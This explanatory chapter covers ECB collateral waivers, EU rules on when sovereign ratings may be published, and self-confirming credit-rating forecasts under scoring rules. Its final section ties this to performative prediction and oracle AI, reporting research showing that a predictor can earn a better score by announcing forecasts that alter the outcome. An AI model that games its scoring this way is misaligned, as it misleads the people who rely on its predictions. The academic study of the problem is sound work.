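If France were downgraded by one notch, its banks could still borrow from the ECB against French government bonds, because the rating would be well above the ECB's minimum. Greece, Ireland and Portugal were much closer to that minimum in 2010 and 2011, so the ECB decided to lend against their bonds regardless of their ratings. This removed one of the ways a downgrade can cause a default, but it gave the ECB's own opinion of a government much of the power that ratings had held.

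### Minimum ratings and haircuts

When commercial banks put up bonds as collateral with the ECB or a national central bank (together known as the Eurosystem), they can only borrow less than the bonds are worth. The gap, called a haircut, protects the central bank, which has to sell the bonds if the bank that pledged them fails. Under an ECB guideline (2024), the haircut depends on the type of bond, how long it has left to run, how it pays interest, and its rating.

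In January 2017 the Canadian agency DBRS cut Italy from the A range to the BBB range. Under the haircut schedule at the time, this changed how much a bank could borrow against €10 billion of fixed-rate Italian government bonds with seven to ten years left.

| Rating that counts | Haircut | Most the bank can borrow |
|---|---|---|
| A- or higher | 3% | €9.70 billion |
| BBB+ to BBB- | 11.5% | €8.85 billion |
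| Below BBB- | Bonds not accepted | Nothing |

DBRS's decision reduced such a bank's borrowing capacity by €850 million, to €8.85 billion. If the bonds had also lost 5% of their market value, the total reduction would have been about €1.3 billion. A fall below BBB- would have eliminated the whole €8.85 billion at once.

Banks are major buyers of their own government's debt. If they can no longer borrow against it, they lose a reason to buy more and may have to lend less or sell the bonds they hold, as the news agency AFP explained in Suid-Kaap Forum's *ECB says could accept junk bonds as collateral for loans* (2020).

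### Why one agency could decide

When agencies disagree about a eurozone government, the ECB uses the highest rating given by an agency it accepts. In April 2010, S&P and Fitch rated Greece in the BBB range, which would have meant a 5% haircut. But Moody's still rated it A2, and the journalist Treeck reported that the haircut would apply only if Moody's cut Greece by at least two more notches.

For several years DBRS was the agency that mattered most, although it was much smaller than S&P, Moody's and Fitch. Those three all rated Portugal as junk from early 2012 until September 2017, while DBRS kept it at its equivalent of BBB-. After Portugal left its rescue programme in May 2014, only the DBRS rating kept its bonds eligible. In September 2023 DBRS became the first accepted agency to return Greece to investment grade, which made Greek bonds eligible under the ordinary rules.

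In Manso's model, a contract that uses the higher of two ratings leaves only the soft equilibrium. The ECB's rule has a similar effect, since one harsh agency cannot exclude a country on its own. But once only one agency still rates a country favourably, that agency's next decision may determine whether the country's banks can use its bonds at all.

The ECB has since accepted a fifth agency, the Berlin firm Scope (Gomes and Piloiu, *Added Scope*, 2024). Scope promised to give more weight to the eurozone's improved ability to handle crises, according to The Star's *New ECB rating agency puts weight on protection* (2023). If Scope therefore rates governments more generously than its rivals, the ECB will use Scope's rating.

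### The waivers of 2010 and 2011

The ECB had lowered its minimum rating from A- to BBB- after Lehman Brothers collapsed, and planned to raise it back at the end of 2010. In March 2010 its president, Jean-Claude Trichet, said it would keep the lower minimum, as ForexLive reported. Trichet later insisted that the change was not made for any particular country, but investors had been worrying that Greek bonds would become ineligible.

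On 3 May, six days after S&P cut Greece to junk, the ECB (2010) suspended the minimum rating for Greek government bonds altogether. It said that it considered Greece's programme of budget cuts and reforms appropriate and that the government was committed to carrying it out. The ECB did the same for Ireland in March 2011. The ECB (2011) then suspended the minimum for Portugal on 7 July, two days after Moody's cut Portugal to junk.

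None of the three countries needed a waiver on the day it received one, because at least one agency still rated each of them investment grade. The waivers protected against later downgrades. MercoPress (2010) pointed out that Greek bonds would stay eligible even if Moody's and Fitch followed S&P in rating them below investment grade, and both had done so by early 2011.

In September 2012 the ECB extended the suspension to any government that qualified for its new bond-purchase programme or was in an EU-IMF rescue programme, provided it kept to the conditions.

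### Greek bonds go in and out of eligibility

Greece's status changed repeatedly.

| From | Could banks use Greek government bonds? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| May 2010 | Yes | Rescue programme approved |
| 28 February 2012 | No | Debt restructuring under way |
| 8 March 2012 | Yes | Other eurozone governments backed the bonds |
| 25 July 2012 | No | That backing expired |
| December 2012 | Yes | Favourable review of the second programme |
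| 11 February 2015 | No | Review of the programme in doubt |
| 29 June 2016 | Yes, with special haircuts | Review of the third programme completed |
| 21 August 2018 | No | Third programme over |
| April 2020 | Yes | Pandemic measures |

In February 2012 S&P declared Greece in "selective default" because the government had asked private lenders to accept losses. The ECB's rules barred collateral in default, according to Treasury & Risk's *ECB No Greek Debt as Collateral* (2012), even when the minimum rating was waived. In *Eligibility of Greek bonds used as collateral in Eurosystem monetary policy operations* (2012), the ECB referred the affected banks to emergency liquidity assistance (ELA), under which a national central bank lends at its own risk and usually at a higher interest rate.

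Greek bonds became eligible as ECB collateral again in March, under a buy-back scheme with €35 billion of backing from the eurozone's rescue fund (ECB, *Eligibility of bonds issued or guaranteed by the Greek government*, 2012). They became ineligible again when the scheme expired in July, as the ECB announced in *Collateral Eligibility Of Bonds Issued Or Guaranteed By The Greek Government* (2012).

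The end of Greece's waiver in 2018 shows that eligibility could be only loosely linked to a country's finances. BusinessLIVE's *Greece to lose access to cheap European Central Bank money* (2018) explains that only countries in rescue programmes could have a waiver. Greece therefore lost its waiver by completing its programme, as the ECB (2018) confirmed on 10 August. Fitch raised Greece's rating by two notches the same day, but the rating was still junk.

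### How much difference the waivers made

Yields did not fall noticeably when the ECB granted the early waivers. The Greek ten-year yield was about as high in May 2010 as in April, although May also brought the rescue loans and the ECB's first purchases of Greek bonds. When Portugal received its waiver, The Irish Times reported no sign of easing in bond markets, and the Irish ten-year yield jumped above 13.4%. This is weak evidence against the waivers, since yields might have risen further without them. But it suggests that lenders worried mainly about whether the governments would repay, which a collateral rule cannot settle.

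The effect on bank funding is easier to measure. In mid-2016 the Bank of Greece lowered the ceiling on emergency liquidity assistance (ELA) by €7 billion to €61.1 billion, partly because of the waiver's return, according to ThePressProject's *ECB reinstates waiver for Greek bonds*. The first €3 billion of the reduction came before the waiver took effect, so the waiver can account for at most €4 billion. ELA cost Greek banks about 1.5 percentage points more than ordinary ECB loans, so the waiver saved them no more than €60 million a year. In 2018 banks had to replace up to €3.5 billion with more expensive funding, according to Gulf Times' *Greek banks face higher costs post bailout*.

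These sums are small because Greek banks had few government bonds left after the restructuring. In 2010 they held more than €40 billion of them. If those bonds had all become ineligible at once, only the central bank could have provided enough replacement funding. The early waivers probably mattered much more than the later ones, though no one can know whether they prevented a run.

### Who bears the risk

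The case for a waiver is that it breaks the loop between ratings and bank funding. An agency can downgrade a borrower without making the borrower's banks ineligible for central bank loans, so investors have one less reason to sell before a downgrade.

The waiver means the central bank may take a loss. Suppose it lends a bank 95 against bonds worth 100, and the government then defaults, leaving the bonds worth 25. The bank, which probably owned many more of the same bonds, fails too, so the central bank loses 70. A haircut of 75% would have protected it fully, but would also have defeated the purpose of the waiver.

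Refusing a waiver is also risky, because the central bank has usually already lent to the same banks and the refusal may cause a default that would not otherwise have happened. As with the buyer of last resort in the loan example, the added risk of granting one is small if the government is sound but large if it cannot repay on any terms, as was probably true of Greece in 2010. The €35 billion scheme of 2012 moved some of the risk to other governments, whose voters could at least hold them responsible for it.

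The Irish Examiner's *Worry for banks over ECB move* also objected that banks with access to cheap funds might keep bad assets instead of recognising their losses. Haircuts based on a realistic price would reduce this problem, but a bank could still delay recognising the losses for as long as the central bank kept lending.

### February 2015: a forecast about a negotiation

On 25 January 2015 Greek voters elected a government that had promised to renegotiate the rescue programme. Ten days later the ECB withdrew its waiver of the minimum rating for Greek government bonds used as collateral. Greece's rating had been junk throughout, so no downgrade had crossed a threshold. In *Eligibility of Greek bonds used as collateral in Eurosystem monetary policy operations* (2015), the ECB said it was "currently not possible to assume a successful conclusion of the programme review".

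This was a forecast, and publishing it could affect whether it came true. Suppose the review has a 70% chance of success if the ECB keeps the waiver and a 40% chance if it withdraws it, because withdrawal frightens depositors and makes it harder for the government to sell debt to Greek banks. Suppose also that the ECB keeps the waiver only if it thinks success is more likely than not. If it expects success, it keeps the waiver and the 70% chance justifies its decision, but if it expects failure, it withdraws the waiver and the 40% chance justifies that decision too. Greece is the same in both cases, so the ECB selects the outcome much as a rater does in the loan example.

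The decision's direct effect was modest. Merler, in *ECB collateral damages on Greece*, reports that Greek banks were borrowing about €56 billion from the Eurosystem at the end of 2014 but had pledged few government bonds. Monokroussos (2015), in *ECB lifts eligibility waver on debt*, estimated that the decision would mainly affect about €9.5 billion of short-term government debt held by domestic banks. Moving all of this debt to emergency liquidity assistance (ELA) would have cost roughly €140 million a year.

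The indirect effect was probably larger. The banks now depended on ELA, which the ECB's Governing Council could limit. Fin24's *ECB hardens line on Greek bonds* (2015) described the decision as increasing the pressure on Greece over the renegotiation. Private deposits fell from about €160 billion in December 2014 to about €120 billion in July 2015. On 28 June, after the government had called a referendum on its lenders' terms, the ECB refused to raise the ELA ceiling further. Greece closed its banks for three weeks and missed a payment to the IMF. The programme expired without a completed review, as forecast in February.

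That accuracy does not show that failure was inevitable, or that the ECB caused it, since more than €12 billion of deposits left in January, mostly before the decision, and the government was openly rejecting the programme's terms. The February decision worsened the run. The refusal in June came closer to determining the outcome, because the banks could not stay open without more central bank cash. In both cases the ECB had independent reasons to expect failure, so 2015 is a less pure example of a self-fulfilling judgement than the arithmetic above. But it does show that the feedback remains when the central bank can withdraw a waiver.

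When the ECB (2016) restored the waiver in June 2016, it cited Greece's commitment to the new programme and said it expected continued compliance.

### The 2020 freeze and the rules in 2026

In the pandemic the ECB acted before any downgrades had caused a problem, and it did not require a reform programme. On 22 April 2020 the ECB (2020) announced that bonds rated at least BBB- on 7 April would stay eligible as collateral after a downgrade unless they fell below BB. New bonds from the same issuers would also qualify, which matters for a government that has to keep selling them. The ECB wanted to "avoid potential procyclical dynamics". It still based haircuts on the actual rating, so a downgrade still had some effect.

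The freeze lowered the minimum rating by two notches instead of removing it. On the ECB's rating scale, the ordinary minimum corresponds to a default probability of up to 0.40% over a year, and the temporary minimum to one of up to 1.50%. An analyst quoted in BloombergQuint's *ECB to accept some junk rated debt as collateral for bank* approved of the ECB taking on the extra credit risk. Greek bonds were already below BBB-, so they needed a separate exception, which Protothema's *ECB eases collateral rules, accepts junk-rated Greek debt* (2020) reported on 7 April.

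Fitch cut Italy to BBB- six days after the freeze began. The Italian ten-year yield averaged about 1.8% in both April and May. The ECB's large bond purchases probably did more to hold the yield down than the freeze did, especially since DBRS still rated Italy two notches above the minimum.

The ECB extended the freeze into 2022 and then let it lapse. In 2026 the general minimum is again BBB-, and the ECB still uses the best available rating for eurozone governments. For companies and banks, the ECB (2025) decided in February 2025 to switch to the second-best rating, no earlier than August 2026. If there is only one rating, it will lower that rating by one notch, so a company with a single rating of BBB- would become ineligible. The ECB justifies the more lenient rule for governments by saying that it examines them more closely itself, and it reserves the right to depart from any agency's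 rating.

### Bond purchases without a minimum rating

The Transmission Protection Instrument, which the ECB announced in July 2022, lets it buy the bonds of a country whose borrowing costs have risen more than its economic situation warrants. It has no minimum rating, and the Governing Council instead considers whether the country complies with EU budget rules, avoids severe economic imbalances, has sustainable public debt, and follows sound policies, including its commitments under the EU's recovery fund. The Council takes these criteria into account but is not bound by them. France has been under the EU's procedure for excessive deficits since 2024, but that would not rule it out unless the EU found that it had failed to act on the recommended corrections.

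An agency therefore cannot make a country ineligible by downgrading it, but the judgment that debt is sustainable can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose a government owes 120% of national income, its economy grows by 3% a year, and its budget is balanced before interest. If it pays 3% interest on average, its debt stays at 120% of national income. If it pays 6%, that ratio rises by about 3.5 percentage points in the first year and faster after that. If the Council expects its purchases to lower interest rates, it can call the debt sustainable and buy the bonds. If it takes the market's rates as given, it would find the debt unsustainable and refuse to buy, and those rates would probably persist.

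## European Union limits on when and how often countries are rated

The ECB could ignore a downgrade, but it could not make private lenders ignore it. In 2013 the European Union tried to limit the damage by controlling when agencies publish their ratings of governments. Agencies must now set publication dates in advance and publish while markets are closed. They may depart from the schedule for a good reason, as they did in October 2025 and October 2026 to take negative rating actions on France.

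### What the rules require

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 462/2013* (2013) covers outlooks and watches as well as ratings, because outlooks and watches can move markets just as much. At the end of each December, an agency must publish a calendar of the Fridays in the coming year on which it may announce a decision about each government. If the rating is unsolicited (nobody asked the agency for it), the calendar can include at most three dates. The agency must publish its decisions after markets close and at least an hour before they reopen. DBRS Morningstar's *2022 EU Sovereign, Supranational and Sub-Sovereign Calendar* schedules announcements between 10 p.m. and midnight.

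The table matches the main rules to the part of a spiral that each could interrupt.

| Rule | Danger it addresses |
|---|---|
| Calendar fixed a year ahead | An agency acts just as a government is negotiating or about to borrow |
| At most three dates a year for unsolicited ratings | Several downgrades follow in quick succession |
| Publication while markets are closed | Lenders sell before they have read the reasons |
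| Review at least every six months | A rating grows out of date and then needs a steep cut |
| Individual reports when an agency announces a revision for a group of countries | Doubts about one country spread to its neighbours |

Agencies must also give a government at least a full working day's notice of a decision, up from 12 hours under the earlier rule, so that it can correct factual errors. In August 2011, S&P gave the US Treasury only a few hours' notice, and officials found the $2 trillion error in that time.

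EU rules also bar agencies from recommending policies to governments. Moody's suggestion in 2002 that Japan might try a wealth tax would now break this rule. An agency can still publish a list of what would lead to a downgrade, as S&P did for France in November 2026, and a finance minister will probably read it as advice.

A borrower can sue an agency that breaks the EU's rules intentionally or through gross negligence, if the breach affected the borrower's rating. The borrower would have to show that the rating caused its loss, so a court would face the same problem as the economists who tried to separate the effects of downgrades from those of the news that prompted them.

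*Article 8a Sovereign ratings*, in the online rulebook of the EU's markets regulator (ESMA), gives the calendar rules in the same words as the 2013 text.

### How much a limit on dates could help

In the loan example, a rater first forecast a 36% chance of default and kept correcting that forecast until lenders stopped lending at its seventh announcement. If it could publish only three times before the loan was signed, the spiral would stop partway. Its last forecast would be 38.8%, lenders would charge 163.4, and the borrower would get the loan, with a 41.5% chance of default.

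But this assumes that lenders wait for the agency's rating. At a charge of 163.4, they get back only about 96 on average for each 100 they lend, so a lender who calculated this would ask for more immediately. A rating calendar delays only the agency, so everyone else can still react before it does.

The rule on closing hours has a more practical benefit. S&P cut Greece to junk on Tuesday 27 April 2010, and the other eurozone governments and the IMF agreed on a rescue the following Sunday. If S&P had waited until Friday evening, it would still have acted before the terms were known, as Merkel and Sarkozy complained, but investors would have learned of both the downgrade and the rescue before they could trade again. The rule doesn't guarantee a weekend between a downgrade and the next trading day, however. Fitch's unscheduled cut of Italy in April 2020, for example, came on a Tuesday.

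### Suspending ratings during rescue talks

The calendar was a response to the eurozone crisis. Jones (2014), in *Early spotlight on Portugal, France in new credit ratings calendar*, reports that eurozone officials accused agencies of making the crisis worse by downgrading countries at critical moments. S&P's mistaken notice of a French downgrade, sent during trading hours on 10 November 2011, strengthened the case for regulation. It cannot have been the main cause of the European Commission's proposal, which was published only five days later, after months of preparation. A calendar would not have prevented the mistake either, because S&P had not meant to announce anything.

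Michel Barnier, the commissioner responsible for financial markets, had considered a much stronger measure that would have let ESMA suspend a country's ratings while the country was negotiating a rescue. The Commission left this out of its proposal, and Barnier said the idea needed more work.

Critics objected that investors would treat a suspended rating as bad news. Suppose an agency would have downgraded 60% of the countries whose ratings ESMA suspends, and that investors put the risk of default at 40% for a downgraded country and 10% for the others. With the ratings suspended, investors cannot tell the two groups apart, so they assign every country a 28% risk. A country that would have kept its rating then looks almost three times as risky as it would have without the suspension. If such countries could ask for an exemption, those that did not ask would look riskier still, until a suspended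 rating meant much the same as a downgrade.

This objection is weaker if the suspension applies automatically to every country in rescue talks, because investors already know about the talks and would learn nothing new from the suspension. An agency's silence on an ordinary scheduled date seems harmless for a similar reason. Scope Ratings' *Scope's 2025 Sovereign and Public Sector Calendar and Rating Actions to date* (2025) shows that the agency took no action on at least seven of the governments and institutions scheduled for 17 January 2025, including Poland and Slovakia.

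An automatic suspension of ratings would still have been a bad idea, because many rules and mandates require a minimum rating. Unless these were rewritten first, an unrated bond might fail to meet the minimum, just as a junk bond does. Suspension would also have removed good ratings that could reassure lenders.

### Fitch's unscheduled warning to France

Moody's and S&P announced their autumn 2026 decisions on France on scheduled dates, but Fitch did not. MNI's *Sovereign Rating Review Calendar* gives Fitch's 2026 dates for France as 6 March and 28 August. Fitch lowered the French outlook to negative on 30 October, a date for which the calendar lists only Slovakia. MNI warns that agencies may adjust their schedules during the year. But Morningstar reports that Fitch said in October it would review France again by the end of February, six months after the August date. This suggests that Fitch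 treated the October decision as an extra one.

Under the regulation, an agency may depart from its schedule only if it needs to do so to meet certain other duties, such as taking all relevant information into account and disclosing its ratings promptly. The agency must explain the departure in detail, and the European Parliament and Council added that departures should not be routine. When Fitch lowered Bulgaria's outlook ahead of schedule in 2020, it said it believed it could act early if a change in a country's creditworthiness made it inappropriate to wait for the next scheduled date.

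Its published reason in October 2026 was that France's position had worsened since August. Xinhua gives the figures.

| Forecast for France | August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth, 2026 | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Economic growth, 2027 | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Public debt in 2028, share of national income | 122.7% | about 124% |

The French government had also raised its own projection of the 2027 deficit, before any new measures, from 5.9% to 6.4% of national income. Fitch cited higher bond yields too.

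It is debatable whether this justified acting early. The debt expected two years later had risen by little more than one percentage point, which is not an emergency, and by February Fitch would have known whether parliament had passed a budget. But an agency that has already changed its mind misleads investors if it says nothing for four months. Euronews' *Fitch to unveil France rating* (2026) quotes Hadrien Camatte, an economist at the bank Natixis, who said on the day of the August review that a negative outlook could not be ruled out. The warning nine weeks later was therefore not a great surprise.

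S&P had done something similar a year earlier. The French Finance Ministry's *France’s credit ratings from the major agencies* listed 28 November 2025 as S&P's next rating date, but S&P cut France to A+ on 17 October, according to The Corner's *Moody’s maintains France’s rating at Aa3 but downgrades outlook*.

Removing the exception would be hard to justify. South Korea's usable reserves fell by two-thirds in November 1997, and a rating that nobody could change for months would have been worthless to lenders. But the exception also makes the limit on dates weakest when downgrades and rising borrowing costs are feeding each other. If one agency's downgrade raises a country's borrowing costs, another agency can cite the increase as new information that justifies acting before its own scheduled date. The calendar therefore offers much less protection when a country's position is changing every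 week than when agencies have no urgent reason to act.

### What happens before a scheduled date

Fixing the dates of rating decisions concentrates the risk of a downgrade on those dates. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an agency will downgrade a government within six months, and that a downgrade would lower the price of the government's bonds by 2%. If the agency could act in any week, a lender who bought the bonds would expect to lose about 0.02% in the first week. If it could act only on one particular Friday, a lender who bought that afternoon would expect to lose 0.6% over the weekend.

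A government knows the date from the previous December, so it can often avoid this by selling its bonds afterwards. It has less choice if a large debt comes due that week. Lenders then know when the decision will come and that other lenders know too, so the date could help to coordinate a run. The danger seems modest for France, where no single date is decisive. According to MNI, five agencies had ten dates for France in 2026, spread over eight Fridays.

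Something other than Moody's decision probably caused most of the fall in French yields around its October 2026 announcement. Yields peaked the day before the announcement, which could reflect investors' fear of the scheduled decision, but about three-quarters of the fall between that peak and the following Monday came before Moody's published.

Prices can also move early because news of a rating change leaks. *The adverse effects of systematic leakage* examined stock markets around changes in government ratings from 1988 to 2012. Share indices fell abnormally in the days before a downgrade, even without rumours of one or other bad news. The falls were larger in countries with weaker institutions, and partly reversed after the announcement. The study attributes the early falls to leaks, since agencies consult officials several days before they publish. Some investors may have predicted the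 downgrades, but that would not easily explain why the falls were larger where institutions were weaker.

The 2013 rules could reduce leaks or increase them. They treat an unpublished rating as inside information and restrict who may receive it, but they also give governments longer notice. As a result, when an agency publishes on a Friday night, some officials know the decision while markets are trading that day.

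The leakage data end before the first calendar took effect in January 2014, so they cannot show whether the calendar helped. Comparing market reactions before and after that date would overstate the calendar's effect, because the ECB's promise of July 2012 had already calmed eurozone bond markets. A better test would compare scheduled and unscheduled decisions after 2014, but this would also be difficult because agencies depart from the calendar when the news is unusually bad.

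### Making rules depend less on ratings

Another approach is to change what happens after a downgrade. In October 2010 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, endorsed principles for reducing reliance on ratings. It wanted banks and investors to assess borrowers themselves, and central banks to avoid mechanical rules that could suddenly make a bond ineligible as collateral. The ECB's waivers were meant to remove that danger.

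The United States had already passed a stronger version in section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, which gave federal agencies a year to review their regulations and replace ratings with other standards of creditworthiness. The work took much longer, with banking regulators finishing their new capital rules in 2013 and the SEC still removing references to ratings in 2023.

For foreign government bonds, American banks now use risk classifications from the OECD instead of ratings. A rich member country without a classification gets a risk weight of zero unless it has recently defaulted, in which case the weight is 150%. With a minimum capital ratio of 8%, a bank needs no capital against $100 of such a country's bonds before a default and $12 afterwards. A downgrade to junk doesn't change the requirement. The rule removes one source of self-fulfilling downgrades, but it gives banks no reason to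 hold more capital as the risk of default grows.

The EU was more cautious. Under the 2013 regulation, financial firms must make their own credit assessments and may not rely "solely or mechanistically" on ratings. European supervisors had until the end of 2013 to remove from their guidelines any references that encouraged such reliance. The Commission was to work towards deleting all regulatory uses of ratings from EU law by 2020, if it found suitable alternatives. The deadline passed, but EU capital rules for banks and insurers still use ratings, as do the ECB's collateral rules.

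Official reliance on ratings has therefore fallen further in American federal regulation than in Europe. Private reliance is harder to change. The EU asks supervisors to examine how firms use ratings in their contracts and to encourage firms to soften the effects of those references, but it does not ban rating triggers or investment mandates that refer to ratings.

Rule changes could help without ending the feedback, since bond yields responded to Moody's first ratings in 1909, before any regulation mentioned ratings. Replacing ratings with market spreads, as Macey suggested for triggers after Enron, would make banks react to fear even faster.

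## Which self-confirming forecast an accuracy-seeking rater chooses

Rules about publication dates and about who may rely on ratings don't determine which rating an agency should publish when several would prove accurate. In the loan example, the self-confirming forecasts of default are 9.1%, 33.3% and 100%. Instructing the rater to be accurate doesn't settle the choice among them, and under some common measures of accuracy, the rater scores best with a slightly false forecast.

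### How the measure of accuracy changes the forecast

Calibration, the least demanding measure, requires that 9.1% of borrowers given a 9.1% chance of default do default. All three forecasts pass this test.

Suppose instead that the rater earns a fee for each correct yes-or-no prediction, and that any forecast above 50% counts as predicting default. A forecast of 9.1% then counts as predicting repayment, which is right 90.9% of the time. A forecast of certain default is right every time, because it stops the loan.

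Statisticians usually score the probability itself. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting default as 1 and repayment as 0. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both. Both scoring rules are strictly proper, which means that a forecaster that cannot influence the outcome gets the best expected score only by reporting its true belief.

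The table shows the rater's expected results if lenders believe what it announces.

| Announcement | True probability of default | Correct yes-or-no calls | Brier loss | Logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 97.0% | 0.030 | infinite |
| 1% | 3.6% | 96.4% | 0.036 | 0.177 |
| 9.1% | 9.1% | 90.9% | 0.083 | 0.305 |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 0.222 | 0.637 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

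A forecast of certain default scores best on every measure except calibration. If a regulator banned forecasts that stop the loan, the best announcement under the Brier score would be 0%, although the true risk would then be 3%. Under the logarithmic score, the best announcement would be about 1%, with a true risk of about 3.6%. The rater would not announce 0% because that score's penalty for a default after a 0% forecast is infinite.

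Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, explain why scoring rules that normally reward honesty fail here. If *p* is the announcement and *q* the true probability, the expected Brier loss is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first term is the forecast's error, and the second measures how unpredictable the outcome is. A weather forecaster cannot change *q*, so reducing the error is the only way to improve the score. A rater can also make the outcome more predictable. If it lowers its forecast from 9.1% to 8.1%, the true risk falls to 8.4%. This adds less than 0.00001 to the first term and takes 0.006 off the second. Lowering the forecast further keeps improving the score until the forecast reaches 0%.

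Boeken and colleagues' most general remedy is to score only the forecast's error. If the rater gives the same forecast *p* to *n* similar borrowers and a share *s* of them default, (*p* − *s*)² − *s*(1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1) equals the true squared error on average. This needs at least two borrowers with the same forecast, so it suits companies better than governments. In the loan example, it restores the rater's incentive to be honest, but all three self-confirming forecasts then have a loss of zero, so the choice among them has to be made on grounds other than accuracy.

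### Ways to choose among accurate forecasts

The theories and practices described earlier each imply a choice.

| Selection rule | Forecast it leads to in the loan example |
|---|---|
| Give the rater a small stake in the borrower's survival | 9.1%, or slightly less |
| Let the rater make whichever call has more influence | 100%, if lenders believe the call |
| Test whether the borrower could survive the worst rating | 100% |
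| Have lenders use the lowest of several ratings | 100% |
| Have lenders use the highest of several ratings | 9.1% |
| Stay near the last rating | 9.1% if the last forecast was below 33.3%, and 100% if it was above |

Staying near the last rating is practical because lenders already expect it. But it preserves bad outcomes as well as good ones, since a borrower that has lost its lenders keeps a forecast that gives them no reason to return. Worst-case testing makes more sense if something other than the rating might push the borrower into the bad outcome.

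A rater that wants to be proved right chooses the rating that has more influence on the outcome. In the rollover game, where lenders also have their own information, that is a bad rating when cash is scarce and a good one when cash is plentiful. Holden, Natvik and Vigier (2013), in *An Equilibrium Model of Credit Rating Agencies*, show that this motive also makes ratings less informative. If the rater thinks default has a 50% chance and publishes exactly that, it will look half wrong whatever happens. A more extreme rating would push the outcome towards the forecast and so improve the rater's record. They compare the rater to a gambler whose bets make the chosen outcome more likely, and who should therefore put everything on one side. In their model, the rater ends up conveying only good news or bad news. Real ratings seem to convey more than that, since default rates differ greatly between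 grades, but raters could still have an incentive to exaggerate.

### How small Manso's fee must be

Only the first rule in the table aims directly at preventing default. Manso proposes that the borrower pay the agency a fee continuously until it defaults. As the fee approaches zero, the agency puts accuracy first and the borrower's survival second, so it picks the accurate policy with the fewest defaults. Manso points out that the issuer-pay model already resembles this arrangement.

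The loan example shows how small the fee has to be. Suppose the rater's only penalty is its squared error, which is at most 1, and it receives a fee if the borrower repays.

| Fee, as a share of the largest penalty | Announcement | True probability of default |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.6% | 8.7% |
| 1% | 5.5% | 6.6% |
| 4% or more | 0% | 3.0% |

A fee of 0.1% barely distorts a sound borrower's rating. But suppose every possible revenue falls by 5, so that certain default is the only self-confirming forecast. The same fee would then lead the rater to announce a default risk of 20.5% when the true risk is 21.7%. Lenders who believed this forecast would make the loan and get back an average of only 98.5 for each 100 lent. The error is just over one percentage point, but it determines whether the borrower gets the loan. Near a credit cliff, even a rater with a very small stake in the borrower's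 survival can therefore lead lenders to subsidize the borrower.

A fee cannot fix the ordinary Brier score either. With no fee, the rater announces a 100% chance of default. Once the fee exceeds about 3% of the largest penalty, the rater switches to announcing 0%, and no fee makes it prefer the honest 9.1%.

It is also uncertain whether real fees are small enough. Manso cites Covitz and Harrison, who found that agencies in the corporate bond market act mainly out of concern for their reputation, but also He, Qian and Strahan, who found that agencies gave unduly favourable ratings to large issuers of mortgage-backed securities. A few big clients supplied much of the business in that market, so losing one would have been expensive.

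### Does the bias survive once lenders allow for it?

Holden and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Manso, since in their model a bias towards borrowers makes default more common.

The table applies their formulas to the rollover game under three ways of rewarding the rater. It assumes that lenders' estimates of a country's reserves may be wrong by up to 5 times the maturing debt, that the rater's may be wrong by up to 6 times that debt, and that lenders renew their loans if they see at least a 50% chance of repayment.

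| Reward for correct calls | Rater's cutoff for a good rating | Reserves needed after a good rating | Reserves needed after a bad rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good calls earn twice as much | −1.46 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Bad calls earn twice as much | 2.46 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

If the rater is rewarded equally for correct good and bad ratings, it has no effect on default. If correct good ratings earn more, it gives good ratings to weaker countries, so a good rating no longer reassures anyone, and a bad rating becomes rarer and more alarming. A country with reserves of 0.55 would have been safe without the rater, but with it has about a one-in-three chance of receiving a bad rating and defaulting. A rater biased towards bad ratings has the opposite effect, because its rare good ratings are convincing. Holden and colleagues take this as an argument for having investors pay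 the agencies.

A stronger bias does not always do more harm. Each bad rating becomes more damaging, but fewer countries receive one. In the extreme case, the rater gives bad ratings only to countries that were certain to default anyway.

Manso's model differs from the 2013 model of Holden and colleagues in how lenders respond to ratings. In Manso's model, a given rating always leads to the same interest payment, as it would under a rating trigger, so nobody discounts a generous agency's ratings. In the 2013 model, lenders know the agency's incentives and interpret its ratings accordingly. Holden and colleagues accept that Manso's assumption may be realistic for investors whose rules force them to sell junk bonds, but add that their own argument becomes more important as regulators remove ratings from such rules.

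The other difference is that Manso's rater sees the firm's cash flow exactly and uses its bias only to choose between equally accurate policies. In the 2013 model, the rater has poor information and no equally accurate policies to choose between, so a bias leads it to give up some accuracy for a larger reward.

This second difference suggests that a small bias could help even if lenders fully understand it. Suppose the rater in the loan example announces 9.1%. Lenders may know that it wants the borrower to survive, but they can work out that 9.1% will be correct if they all believe it. If the rater announces 0% instead, lenders can tell that the true risk would be at least 3%, so they have reason to ignore the forecast. The same reasoning applies to the well-informed rater in Holden and colleagues' 2016 draft. That rater could use any cutoff between 0 and 1 and always be right. If it slightly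 preferred survival, it would choose a very low cutoff, and lenders could still trust its good ratings because they would come true.

A bias therefore seems useful when an agency uses it to choose between forecasts that would each be accurate, but self-defeating when the agency sacrifices accuracy to it. The agency may find it hard to limit itself to the first use, because lenders who cannot see its information may be unable to tell whether it has done so.

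### AI predictors that change what they predict

Machine-learning researchers study the same problem under the name performative prediction. Traffic forecasts change which roads drivers take, for example, and developers then train the next model on the resulting traffic. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues distinguish two goals, and a model can meet either one without meeting the other. A performatively stable model is the best one for the data that its own use produces, so retraining would not change it. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is scored on the data that its own use would produce.

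In the loan example, all three self-confirming forecasts are stable. If the rater cannot stop the loan, the optimal forecast under the Brier score is 0%. That forecast is not stable, because a rater that saw the results would raise it to 3%.

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues apply this distinction to oracle AI, a proposed type of system that answers questions but does not pursue goals of its own. They prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has cases where the best-scoring forecast is not self-confirming, even though exactly one self-confirming forecast exists. They also show that this normally happens under fairly mild conditions.

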